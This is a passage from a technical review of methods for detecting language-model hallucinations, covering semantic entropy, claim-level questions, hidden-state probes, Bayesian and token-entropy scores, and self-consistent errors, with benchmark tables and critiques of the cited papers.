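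A claim can also lose its context. If the biography continues "She moved to London three years later", the claim on its own doesn't identify the person or the year. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reduces this problem by splitting the whole text at once instead of sentence by sentence, and rewriting each claim so that it makes sense alone. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (2024) likewise uses a prompt that specifies "standalone self-contained facts". Even a full name may not be enough, because if two people are called Elena Marsh, the fresh answers may be about both of them, and a correct claim will get a high score.

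**Writing questions.** Bouchard and colleagues show that it is hard to write a good question for a very small claim, such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor." "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the model's answers may vary even if it has learned all of this. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one right answer but reveals it, so the model may answer yes every time, whether or not it has learned the fact. A question about a larger claim that lists all her professions works better, because it has one right answer and doesn't reveal it.

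Whoever sets up the method has to decide how much of the passage to show the model when it answers each question. Showing the earlier text makes the question clear, but any mistake in that text can influence the new answers. Fan and colleagues ask each question in a separate session without the passage.

The judge can merge or split answers wrongly, as it can with short answers. Combining the claim scores into one score for the passage can also introduce errors. Bouchard and colleagues found that averaging worked best overall, and that using only the least certain claim lowered the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

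### How well claim questions work

Bouchard and colleagues found that the simpler method did clearly better than claim questions. The table shows the AUROC range across the five models.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.724–0.794 | 0.669–0.718 |
| Questions about each claim | 0.618–0.654 | 0.555–0.590 |

The lower row reports the best of several methods for comparing the answers. In eight of the ten combinations of model and question set, the best method was an entailment model's estimate that the answers did not contradict each other, so semantic entropy usually did worse than the table shows.

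This only partly tests the 2024 scheme. Bouchard and colleagues split the text into smaller claims than the Oxford team did, and they note that the Oxford team got better results. Bouchard and colleagues' formula for claim questions also compares the fresh answers only with each other, so a claim that all the answers contradict would look certain.

In Fan and colleagues' tests on biographies, claim-response entailment, the share of sampled answers that entail a claim, had an average AUROC of 0.833 across six models, compared with 0.705 for a score based on token probabilities in answers to claim questions. Someone checking long answers should therefore try claim-response entailment first, and add claim questions only if they improve results on graded examples.

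Asking about individual claims can reveal errors that comparing whole answers misses, because whole answers can agree on a false story. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a biography to fit. Several samples tell much the same story, so comparing them shows little uncertainty. When asked separately about the person's profession, the model gives inconsistent answers. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found a related effect in questions where ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then a false explanation for it. ChatGPT could identify 67 percent of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87 percent. They call this hallucination snowballing, because an early mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

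### Fabrications that follow other fabrications

Semantic entropy may be worse at detecting mistakes that depend on earlier ones. Chakrabarti tested this in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a July 2026 preprint, using four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers to open-domain prompts, and Claude, with web search, marked each claim as supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti calls the unsupported claims fabrications.

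To score a claim, the program took 25 complete answers that the same model had written to the same prompt. An entailment model classified each answer as entailing the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The score was the entropy of the shares of answers in these three groups, so it could not exceed log 3, or 1.10. The table compares the first fabrication with those that directly followed it.

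| Model size (parameters) | Mean score, first fabrication | Mean score, later ones | Number of first fabrications | Number of later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| 4 billion | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| 8 billion | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Scores were 28 to 34 percent lower on later fabrications than on first ones, although the later ones were nearly four times as common (10,900 versus 2,858). The number of later fabrications for each first one fell with model size, from six in the smallest model to just over two in the largest.

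Chakrabarti's explanation is that once a false claim is in the text, the model conditions every later token on it, so the next words can be easy to predict even though they are false. In the experiments, the model's uncertainty about its next token jumped at the start of a fabrication and fell by half within one token. Its disagreement with a larger Qwen3 model took about three to five tokens to halve.

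The preprint has other evidence for this explanation. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the 8-billion-parameter model fabricated 50 percent of the claims directly after a fabrication and 29 percent of those after a supported claim. Part of that gap could arise because difficult facts tend to appear near each other in an answer.

Chakrabarti also ran a larger model alongside the smaller one and adjusted the smaller model's token probabilities to reduce the spread of the disagreement between them without changing its average. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35 to 74 percent in six models from three families. Those figures use the best setting for each model, chosen after seeing the results, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. They still suggest that some errors come from how the text is generated and not just from missing knowledge.

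The explanation fits the semantic entropy result less well. The 25 answers used for scoring are separate replies to the original prompt, so none continues from the mistake in the answer being checked. They could still repeat the same story, as in Fan and colleagues' example. But the score is also low when the other answers don't mention the claim at all. Suppose a biography invents a book by Marsh and then adds that it won a prize. If none of the 25 other answers mentions the prize, the entailment model puts them all in the "neither" group, and the score is zero, the same as if all 25 had confirmed it. One answer outside that group would raise the score to 0.17, and three would raise it to 0.37, which is roughly the range in the table. Later fabrications may get lower scores simply because no other answer mentions them.

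The comparison also covers only unsupported claims, so it doesn't show whether the later fabrications score as low as true claims do. Chakrabarti does not claim to beat any named detector and leaves open a direct comparison on these later claims. No human has checked a sample of Claude's labels.

The 2024 scheme would score these claims differently, because it generates a question about each one. The model has to name a prize or say that it doesn't know, and an invented prize may well change from one answer to the next. The scheme is less reliable if the question repeats an earlier mistake. If Marsh was really a chemist, but the passage calls her a botanist and falsely claims that she studied botany, the question "What did the botanist Elena Marsh study at university?" will probably get the answer "botany" every time, and the false claim will score zero. It would be safer to write the question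 using only the name and the details in the user's original prompt, and to add facts from the passage only after checking them separately.

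## Predicting semantic entropy from hidden states, and other ways to cut the cost

Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as simply answering the question, because it usually needs 5 to 10 extra answers. In their own tests they sampled ten, and they describe the sampling methods there as needing 10 times as much computation as methods that use one answer. Grouping the answers adds a little more computation if a small entailment model judges them, and much more if a large language model does.

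The relative increase in computation also depends on the lengths of the prompt and the output. A server can process a long prompt once and reuse the result for every sample, so ten extra one-line answers about a long document add relatively little computation. A model that writes pages of reasoning before a short answer has to generate that reasoning again for every sample. Generating the samples in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Checking a long answer claim by claim multiplies the computation again.

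The alternatives that need the least computation don't require sampling once they are in use. For example, Kossen and colleagues' semantic entropy probe is a linear classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether a question's semantic entropy would be high.

### How to build a probe

A developer needs the samples only to make the training data. The steps are:

1. The model answers a training question once with greedy decoding, and a program saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
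2. The model answers the same question ten more times at a temperature of 1. The program groups these answers and computes the discrete score.
3. After processing all the training questions, the program chooses a threshold and labels each question "high" or "low".
4. Logistic regression learns to predict the label from the saved hidden state.

Training the probe doesn't involve checking whether answers are right, so the developer doesn't need an answer key. Kossen and colleagues used existing question sets to make comparisons easy, but they suggest that developers could train future probes on text without answers, such as questions written by another language model.

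The threshold γ* is the one that keeps the scores in each group as close as possible to that group's average:

γ* = the γ that minimises Σ (*H*ⱼ − *H̄*low)² + Σ (*H*ⱼ − *H̄*high)²

Here *H*ⱼ is the semantic entropy of question *j*. The left sum covers questions with scores below γ, the right sum covers the rest, and *H̄*low and *H̄*high are the average scores of the two groups. Suppose six questions have scores of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.61 and 2.03.

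| Low group | High group | Total of the two sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.90, 1.61, 2.03 | 1.7 |
| 0, 0, 0.33 | 0.90, 1.61, 2.03 | 0.7 |
| 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90 | 1.61, 2.03 | 0.6 |
| 0, 0, 0.33, 0.90, 1.61 | 2.03 | 1.9 |

The best threshold lies between 0.90 and 1.61. Kossen and colleagues also tried putting half the questions in each group, which here would move 0.90 to the high group, and got similar but slightly worse results. For long answers from one model, they got a mild improvement by leaving out training questions with scores between the 55th and 80th percentiles, to separate the two groups more.

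The trained probe computes:

*p*(high) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The vector *h* is the hidden state, *w* contains one weight for each of its entries, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Evaluating the formula takes negligible computation compared with generating even one token. The result is the probability that the question has high semantic entropy, not that the answer is wrong.

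Making the labels takes as much compute as running the full method on the training questions. Kossen and colleagues used 2,000 questions for short answers, which required generating 20,000 extra answers, and 1,000 questions for long ones. The probe saves compute overall for anyone who checks more than a few thousand questions with the same model. A different model has different hidden states, so it needs a new probe.

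The training sets are small for the number of weights. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 entries, and for their main comparisons Kossen and colleagues joined the states from five neighbouring layers, so they fit 20,480 weights to 2,000 examples. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights can handle this, but a probe of this size can easily learn quirks of its training questions.

### Before the answer or at its end

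Kossen and colleagues trained some probes on hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model has generated anything, and others at the last token of the finished answer. The probes at the end of the answer did slightly better.

The earlier position works because semantic entropy describes the model's whole spread of possible answers to a question, and the prompt alone determines that spread. The experiment tests whether a linear classifier can recover it from one vector. The small loss in accuracy may be worthwhile, because a system that reads the state before answering can refuse the question, or look up the answer, without generating any tokens.

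The probes improved towards the later layers for short answers, but for full-sentence answers the best results more often came from the middle layers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that this is because the last layers mostly concern the next token, which in a full sentence often has more to do with grammar than with the fact in question.

### How well the probes recover the score

The 2024 tests covered five models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini) and four question sets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open). For short answers, the probes separated questions with high and low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and question set. The AUROC measures how well the probes agree with the semantic entropy computed from sampled answers, which is an imperfect guide to which answers are wrong.

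The top of that range is misleading. The probes for Llama-2-7B did very well on BioASQ even in the early layers, which led Kossen and colleagues to look for a shortcut. BioASQ is the only one of the four sets with many yes-or-no questions, which have only two possible answers and so can't reach the high semantic entropy that open questions can. A probe can therefore predict the label by recognising the form of the question, without detecting anything about what the model has learned.

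The labels are also doubtful for such questions. If the threshold is between 0.90 and 1.61, as in the example above, a model that answers yes five times and no five times gets a score of 0.69 and the label "low", although it is guessing. When training a probe on a mixture of question types, it is probably better to set a separate threshold for yes-or-no questions or leave them out.

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether their probes respond to uncertainty rather than to some accidental feature of the questions. TriviaQA comes with passages that contain the answers, which researchers usually leave out because they make the task too easy. When Kossen and colleagues added the passages, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent and the average sampled entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy was mostly around 0.9 without the passages and fell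 when they were added, even though the probe had never trained on questions with passages.

This is good evidence, with two reservations. The starting accuracy of 26 percent doesn't match the 64.8 percent that Kossen and colleagues report elsewhere for the same model on TriviaQA, so the experiment may have used a different prompt or different questions. Adding a passage also changes the prompt's length and appearance, so the probe may be reacting to the extra text rather than to the information in it. Adding irrelevant passages would have tested this.

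### Comparison with accuracy probes

An accuracy probe is a classifier trained on hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct. Its training labels require an answer key, but because it targets errors directly, it should detect them better than a semantic entropy probe. Kossen and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same amount of data and compared how well they detected wrong answers.

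Semantic entropy probes and accuracy probes performed about equally on questions from the same set as the training data. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference ranged from 2.8 AUROC points (one point is 0.01) in favour of the semantic entropy probe to 2.0 points in favour of the accuracy probe. On new question sets, the accuracy probes were worse in all six combinations. The gap was 10.5 points for Mistral-7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama-2-7B, 6.2 for Llama-3-70B, and 7.9 and 2.2 in the two tests of Llama-2-70B. The gap was especially large on BioASQ.

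Kossen and colleagues describe the new-task test inconsistently. In the main text and an appendix, they say that they trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the other three. In two figure captions, they say that they trained each probe on three sets and tested it on the fourth. The first description is probably right, at least for the averages above, because they say in the appendix that they averaged over all the probes tested on a given question set. If they had trained each probe on three sets, there would have been only one probe per test set and nothing to average.

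A probe trained on only one dataset has little chance to learn which features of a hidden state go with errors in general. Accuracy probes with more varied training data might close some of the gap. The 2024 figures therefore apply to a developer who has one set of graded questions and expects users to ask about something else.

Neither kind of probe matched the methods that draw ten samples. On new tasks, semantic entropy, naive entropy and P(True) (asking the model whether its own answer is true) all had higher AUROCs than the semantic entropy probe.

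A benchmark from June 2026 gives a different ranking. Li and colleagues, whose tests of sampling methods appear above, also tested probes on the same questions. They trained the probes on 60 percent of each dataset and ran the final test on another 20 percent, so the probes were never tested on a new kind of question. The table shows AUROC averaged over eight question-answering datasets. SAPLMA is an accuracy probe, and MIND is trained on hidden states without an answer key.

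| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| SAPLMA | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| MIND | 0.775 | 0.784 | 0.754 | 0.783 |

The probe matches or beats the score it was trained to predict. It can do so because each training label is a noisy estimate from a handful of samples, and a classifier can average out some of that noise. The probe may also have learned which kinds of question in each set the model tends to get wrong, which would help in this test but much less on unfamiliar questions.

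The semantic entropy probe's results were uneven outside question answering. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.825 with Llama-3.1-8B but 0.577 and 0.583 with the two Qwen models, where five-sample semantic entropy did slightly better. The accuracy probe matched or beat the semantic entropy probe on all four models in the table, by as much as 0.16. An accuracy probe is therefore the better choice if a developer has graded questions similar to those users will ask.

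### Is uncertainty easier to predict than correctness?

Kossen and colleagues suggest that their probes generalize better to new tasks than accuracy probes because semantic entropy is a property of the model, so the model's hidden states should encode it. Correctness should be harder to predict because it depends on facts outside the model and on graders who make mistakes. As evidence, they show that on data similar to the training data, their probes predict whether entropy is high or low with a clearly higher AUROC than accuracy probes achieve in predicting correctness.

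This shows that the entropy label is easier to predict, but it doesn't explain the result on new tasks. BioASQ shows that a label can be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to knowledge. And if accuracy probes did worse than entropy probes mainly because correctness is hard to predict from hidden states, they should also have done worse on familiar data, but there the two were about equal.

Another explanation from the same paper fits the pattern better. An accuracy probe may learn features that correlate with correct answers only in its training set, such as a topic the model handles well, and these features would help only on similar questions. Kossen and colleagues present this as a possibility and leave testing it to future work.

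Later evidence also counts against the idea that correctness depends too much on facts outside the model to be predicted reliably. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on whether names, dates and other details in long answers were true, then tested them on mathematics problems, which were not in the training data. The linear probes separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.845 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.864 on Llama-3.3-70B.

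Those probes were trained on about 25,000 answers from five models, a far more varied set of text than the 2024 accuracy probes were trained on. Variety seems to be what matters. In a separate experiment, Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained for short trivia questions when tested on those questions. Probes trained only on trivia stayed about 0.10 behind those trained for long answers when tested on long answers, however many trivia questions they were trained on.

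### Probes for long answers

A semantic entropy probe gives one score per question, so it can't show which part of a long answer may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues score every token as the model generates it, which lets a system flag a doubtful name or date immediately.

To make the labels, Obeso and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 pick out the entities in each answer (such as people, places, dates and citations), search the web, and mark each one as supported or not. The probe reads each token's hidden state about 95 percent of the way through the model's layers. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because the error in "born in 2002" may lie only in the last digits. They also trained a stronger version that adds small adjustable matrices to the model's layers, a technique called LoRA.

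The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. For the long answers, Obeso and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to score individual entities.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers (not in training) | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics (not in training) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

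The advantage on long answers is large and also holds for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On that model, however, the linear probe scored only slightly higher than semantic entropy on TriviaQA (0.918 to 0.910) and slightly lower on mathematics (0.845 to 0.852).

The labels contain mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 percent. When Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure found 81 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details. They also say that the probes target false entities and can miss a sentence that wrongly connects two real entities.

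Even the LoRA probe is not ready for unsupervised use. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of true entities, it catches 72 percent of the false ones. Obeso and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, by stopping Llama-3.3-70B whenever the probe's score for a token got too high. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80 percent of the questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. When the probe reduced the errors meaningfully, about half of the correct answers were lost too.

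LoRA also changes the model that writes the answers, whereas a linear probe only reads from it. Obeso and colleagues limited the side effects by penalising changes to the model's token probabilities during training. On Llama-3.1-8B, this kept the AUROC at 0.890, and the model did about as well as before on a general knowledge test.

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) uses semantic entropy probes in a larger detector that checks answers a model writes from retrieved documents. It builds on ReDeEP, which estimates how much each token depends on the documents and how much on facts stored in the model's weights. Wang replaces both with estimates based on probe scores. The first compares the probe's score for the current token with its scores for the document tokens that the model attends to most. The second measures how much the score changes across a feed-forward layer, the part of the network that researchers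 associate with stored facts. Wang reports accuracy gains of 3 to 10 percent over ReDeEP.

Kossen and colleagues trained their probes to predict the entropy of a whole question, so it isn't clear what a probe's output means at an arbitrary token partway through an answer. Wang also says the probes reduce computation by two orders of magnitude while keeping over 90 percent of the accuracy, but Kossen and colleagues' figures support a 5- to 10-fold reduction, or about one order of magnitude.

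### Getting more from each sample

A system can also keep sampling but draw fewer answers. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, estimate the entropy with Bayesian statistics. They consider every distribution over meanings that could have produced the sample, weight each by how plausible it is, and average their entropies.

If the number of possible meanings *K* is known, the average has an exact formula:

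*E*[*H*] = ψ(*N* + *K*α + 1) − Σ ((*c*ⱼ + α)/(*N* + *K*α)) ψ(*c*ⱼ + α + 1)

*N* is the number of answers and *c*ⱼ the number with meaning *j*. α acts like α imaginary answers added to each meaning before sampling starts, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves like a logarithm. With two possible meanings and α = 1, the estimate is 0.50 before any answers are sampled. It falls to 0.46 after two matching answers, 0.35 after five and 0.25 after ten. The discrete score is zero in the last three cases, although two matching answers are much weaker evidence than ten.

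The full method adds two things to this formula:

- **Token probabilities.** The probability of a meaning must be at least the total probability of the distinct wordings already sampled. If one answer has a probability of 0.95 and only one other meaning is possible, the entropy can't exceed 0.20. This is why the method can work with a single sample. Ciosek and colleagues describe this constraint as the key to good results.
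- **An unknown number of meanings.** They count how many meanings the model's answers have on a small set of training questions, 200 in their tests, and average over those possibilities. This requires no answer key.

The method can also decide how many answers to draw for each question. It tracks the variance of its own estimate and stops when the estimate is precise enough, so easy questions get fewer samples. (Ciosek and colleagues print the rule backwards, as sampling until the variance rises above a limit. Their explanation that a higher limit means fewer samples makes sense only if sampling stops when the variance falls below it.)

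The tests covered Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B on four question sets. Averaged over the 12 combinations, the Bayesian estimate had an AUROC of 0.749 with two samples, compared with 0.677 for the discrete score. With five samples, the figures were 0.781 and 0.765, so most of the advantage was gone.

Ciosek and colleagues claim that their method needs, on average, 41 percent fewer samples than the original to reach the same AUROC. That would reduce ten answers to about six, and the largest possible number of comparisons from 45 to 15. The saving is useful to someone who can read token probabilities but not hidden states, though it is much smaller than a probe's. With only two samples from the Mistral model, however, P(True) did better than their method on real search queries, and the probability of a single answer did better on SQuAD.

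### Scoring one answer from its token probabilities

A team at JPMorgan Chase proposed a method in May 2026 that uses only the answer the user sees. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* defines the Calibrated Entropy Score:

CES = √(*F*(mean) × *F*(max))

A program computes the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each token of the answer, then takes the mean and the maximum of these entropies. The function *F* converts each into the share of tokens in a reference collection that have an entropy at or below that value. The reference tokens come from earlier answers, ideally ones that a grader has marked correct.

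Suppose a ten-token answer has an entropy of 0.1 at nine tokens and 2.1 at the other, perhaps where the model chooses a name. The mean is 0.3 and the maximum is 2.1. If 70 percent of the reference tokens have an entropy of 0.3 or less and 98 percent have an entropy of 2.1 or less, the score is √(0.70 × 0.98) = 0.83. An answer with an entropy of 0.3 at every token would have the same mean but a score of only 0.70. Perplexity and other averages over tokens can miss high entropy at a single token.

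The team compared 17 methods on ten models and eight question sets. The Calibrated Entropy Score had an average rank of 6.29, compared with 6.16 for the best method. Its rank was not significantly different from those of semantic entropy, discrete semantic entropy or Kernel Language Entropy. It had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72 percent of the tests, including all eight question sets on GPT-4o-mini.

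The Calibrated Entropy Score's lead over simpler scores is small. On Llama-3-8B, it beat perplexity on five of the eight question sets and lost on three, and no difference exceeded 0.021. Most of its performance probably comes from the token probabilities rather than the formula. These probabilities mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning, which grouping answers was supposed to separate. The questions all had short answers, though, which leave little room for variation in wording.

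The team used the same 500 answers per test to build the reference and to measure the AUROC, which usually makes a method look better than it is. The effect is probably minor here, because the version that built its reference from all the answers without grading them did as well as the version that used grades. The team lists more serious limits. The score is unreliable for answers under about ten tokens, and it can't detect errors the model makes with high confidence. The score hasn't been tested on long answers.

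### Training the model to judge the question

A model can also learn to predict whether it can solve a problem. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had each model attempt every training problem five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct output, to train each model to choose between solving a problem itself and passing it to a stronger model.

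They scored the choices with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two options. On mathematics with Qwen3-4B, semantic entropy over five answers scored 0.75, and the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. A probe given only the question scored 0.71. The trained model scored 0.80 in the main experiment and 0.85 in another, averaged over three training runs. It generated about 151 tokens per decision, far fewer than five full solutions require.

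The definition of "solvable" puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage. If a model gives five different answers and one of them is right, the problem counts as solvable, but the entropy is at its maximum. Yang and colleagues were predicting whether the model can ever find the answer, whereas semantic entropy helps judge whether a given answer is reliable.

This approach also changes the model's weights, which can damage the model. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the bare labels with ordinary supervised learning, its mathematics performance fell to 13 percent of the original level, while reinforcement learning left that performance essentially unchanged.

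### What access each method needs

| Method | Extra text per question | Access during use | Data needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 5 to 10 answers | Answers only | None |
| Bayesian estimate | Often fewer than 5 answers | Answers and token probabilities | Sampled answers to about 200 questions |
| Calibrated Entropy Score | None | Token probabilities | Several hundred answers, graded if possible |
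| Semantic entropy probe | None | Hidden states | Sampled answers to 1,000 to 2,000 questions |
| Accuracy probe | None | Hidden states | Graded answers |
| Token-level probe for long answers | None | Hidden states (and weights, for LoRA) | Thousands of answers checked against the web |
| Trained self-assessment | About 150 tokens | Weights, for the training | Graded attempts at each problem |

Companies that sell online access to a model generally don't expose its hidden states, so their customers can't train probes on it, though the companies can. Some services return probabilities for at least the most likely tokens at each step, which the Calibrated Entropy Score can use. If a service returns only text, customers can sample answers and use the discrete score, or run the finished text through an open model with its own probe, since Obeso and colleagues found that their probes also work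 on text from other models.

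## Wrong answers the model repeats consistently

Semantic entropy measures only how much a model's answers agree, so it is zero when the model gives the same answer every time, whether that answer is true or false. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer repeated this way a self-consistent error.

### Why drawing more answers doesn't help

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.95 and the right one with probability 0.05. The chance that ten samples are all wrong is 0.95¹⁰, or 60 percent. With five samples, it is 77 percent. When all the samples are wrong, the discrete score is zero.

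With more sampling, the right answer would eventually turn up, but the score would approach the true entropy of only 0.20. A model that gives the right answer with probability 0.95 has the same entropy, so no threshold can separate the two cases.

Semantic entropy misses more of these errors when the sampling temperature is low. Suppose two answers differ in a single token, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, its probability rises to 0.988, and the chance that all ten samples give the wrong answer rises from 35 to 88 percent. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would expose some of these errors but would also cause more false alarms.

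According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), entropy would reflect everything the model is unsure of only if the training data matched the world exactly and the model fit that data without any bias. Neither condition holds for a real model.

OATML says its method can make users "moderately confident" that they have ruled out a careless error, and warns against relying on it for more. False facts or faulty reasoning learned in training, which OATML excludes, can produce the same error every time. For example, a model that has learned to add fractions by adding the numerators together and the denominators together will answer 2/5 when asked for 1/2 + 1/3, whatever the random seed. Training that does not carry over to a new setting can also produce the same error every time. A model trained mostly on American text might always read "03/04" in a British letter as March 4. Deception, which OATML also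 excludes, can produce either repeated or varied answers.

Farquhar told the University of Oxford that the most dangerous failures come when a system "does something bad but is confident and systematic".

### How common these errors are

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, using questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. For each question, they generated one answer with greedy decoding and 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 samples meant the same thing by the two-way entailment test, and as inconsistent otherwise. They left out refusals. The table shows the counts for TriviaQA and the share of errors that were self-consistent, calculated from those counts.

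| Model | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
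| Qwen2.5-72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Tan and colleagues report that self-consistent errors stay stable or even increase as models grow. The count rises steeply among the smallest models, which seldom answer consistently, and is roughly level from about 7 billion parameters upwards. Inconsistent errors fall by more than half from the 7- or 8-billion-parameter models to the largest ones. A large model's errors are therefore more likely to be the kind that semantic entropy can't detect. All of these models date from 2024, so this trend may not hold for current ones.

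When Tan and colleagues varied the number of samples from 1 to 15, the count of self-consistent errors dropped quickly at first and levelled off after about ten. If the model typically repeated these errors with a probability of 0.95 per sample, going from ten samples to 15 would have removed nearly a quarter of them. It must therefore repeat most of the remaining errors with a probability closer to 1, at least at a temperature of 0.5.

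The causes are less clear. One model said that aluminium, rather than magnesium, is the lightest widely used structural metal, and Tan and colleagues found the same mistake on blogs and in informal articles. In another case, the model confused the new moon with the full moon, saying that the moon is new when the earth is between it and the sun. Tan and colleagues point out that these are only individual cases and that tracing the causes would require access to the full training data.

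Other estimates vary with the questions and with how consistency is defined. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, had LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answer each SQuAD question ten times, and found that all ten outputs were identical for about 12 percent of its wrong answers. The share for which all ten had the same meaning is probably higher, because paraphrases of one wrong answer are not identical. *Semantic Energy* reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all the samples agreed were wrong.

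Agreement can be especially misleading on hard multiple-choice questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 percent of the time on graduate-level science questions even when more than 80 percent of its samples agreed. The figure is rough because Ding used runs submitted by students on a graduate course, without a record of the model versions. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50 to 29 percent, which suggests that models often favour an option for its position in the list, whatever it says. Shuffling the options for each sample and grouping the answers by the text of the chosen option makes a preference for one letter show up as disagreement.

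### How well detectors find them

Tan and colleagues then tested several detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the same two question sets. They built one test from self-consistent errors and another from inconsistent errors. Both tests had the same number of wrong answers, mixed with an equal number of right answers. The table shows AUROC averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set.

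| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors, the best of the three methods that need no training. On self-consistent errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, the worst of the three.

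The poor result on self-consistent errors is partly due to how Tan and colleagues defined those errors. They selected wrong answers on which every sample agreed, and tested a score that is zero when every sample agrees. If all the selected errors score zero, the AUROC can't exceed 0.5, and it falls below that whenever some right answers score above zero. For example, if 27 percent of the right answers have a positive score, the AUROC is 0.73/2, or about 0.36, which matches the lowest result. Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, so a few of the selected errors must have received positive scores. This could happen if the ten samples used for the score were drawn separately from the 15 used to define the errors.

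This makes 0.46 a poor measure of how often the method fails in practice, which depends on how common self-consistent errors are. Each AUROC comparison involves one wrong answer, so the AUROC over all errors is the average of the two columns, weighted by the share of each kind of error. With the averages in the table, the AUROC would be 0.86 for a model whose errors are 5 percent self-consistent and 0.75 for one whose errors are 32 percent self-consistent. Those are the shares for the smallest and largest Llama models, so semantic entropy could become clearly less useful as models grow even if it still caught inconsistent errors equally well.

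*The Confidence Manifold* tests semantic entropy on TruthfulQA without selecting errors by whether the model's answers agreed. Average semantic entropy over five answers was 0.115 when the model was wrong and 0.060 when it was right. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and semantic entropy detects errors with an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on hidden states. The paper attributes the small difference to models learning popular misconceptions from people and stating them confidently.

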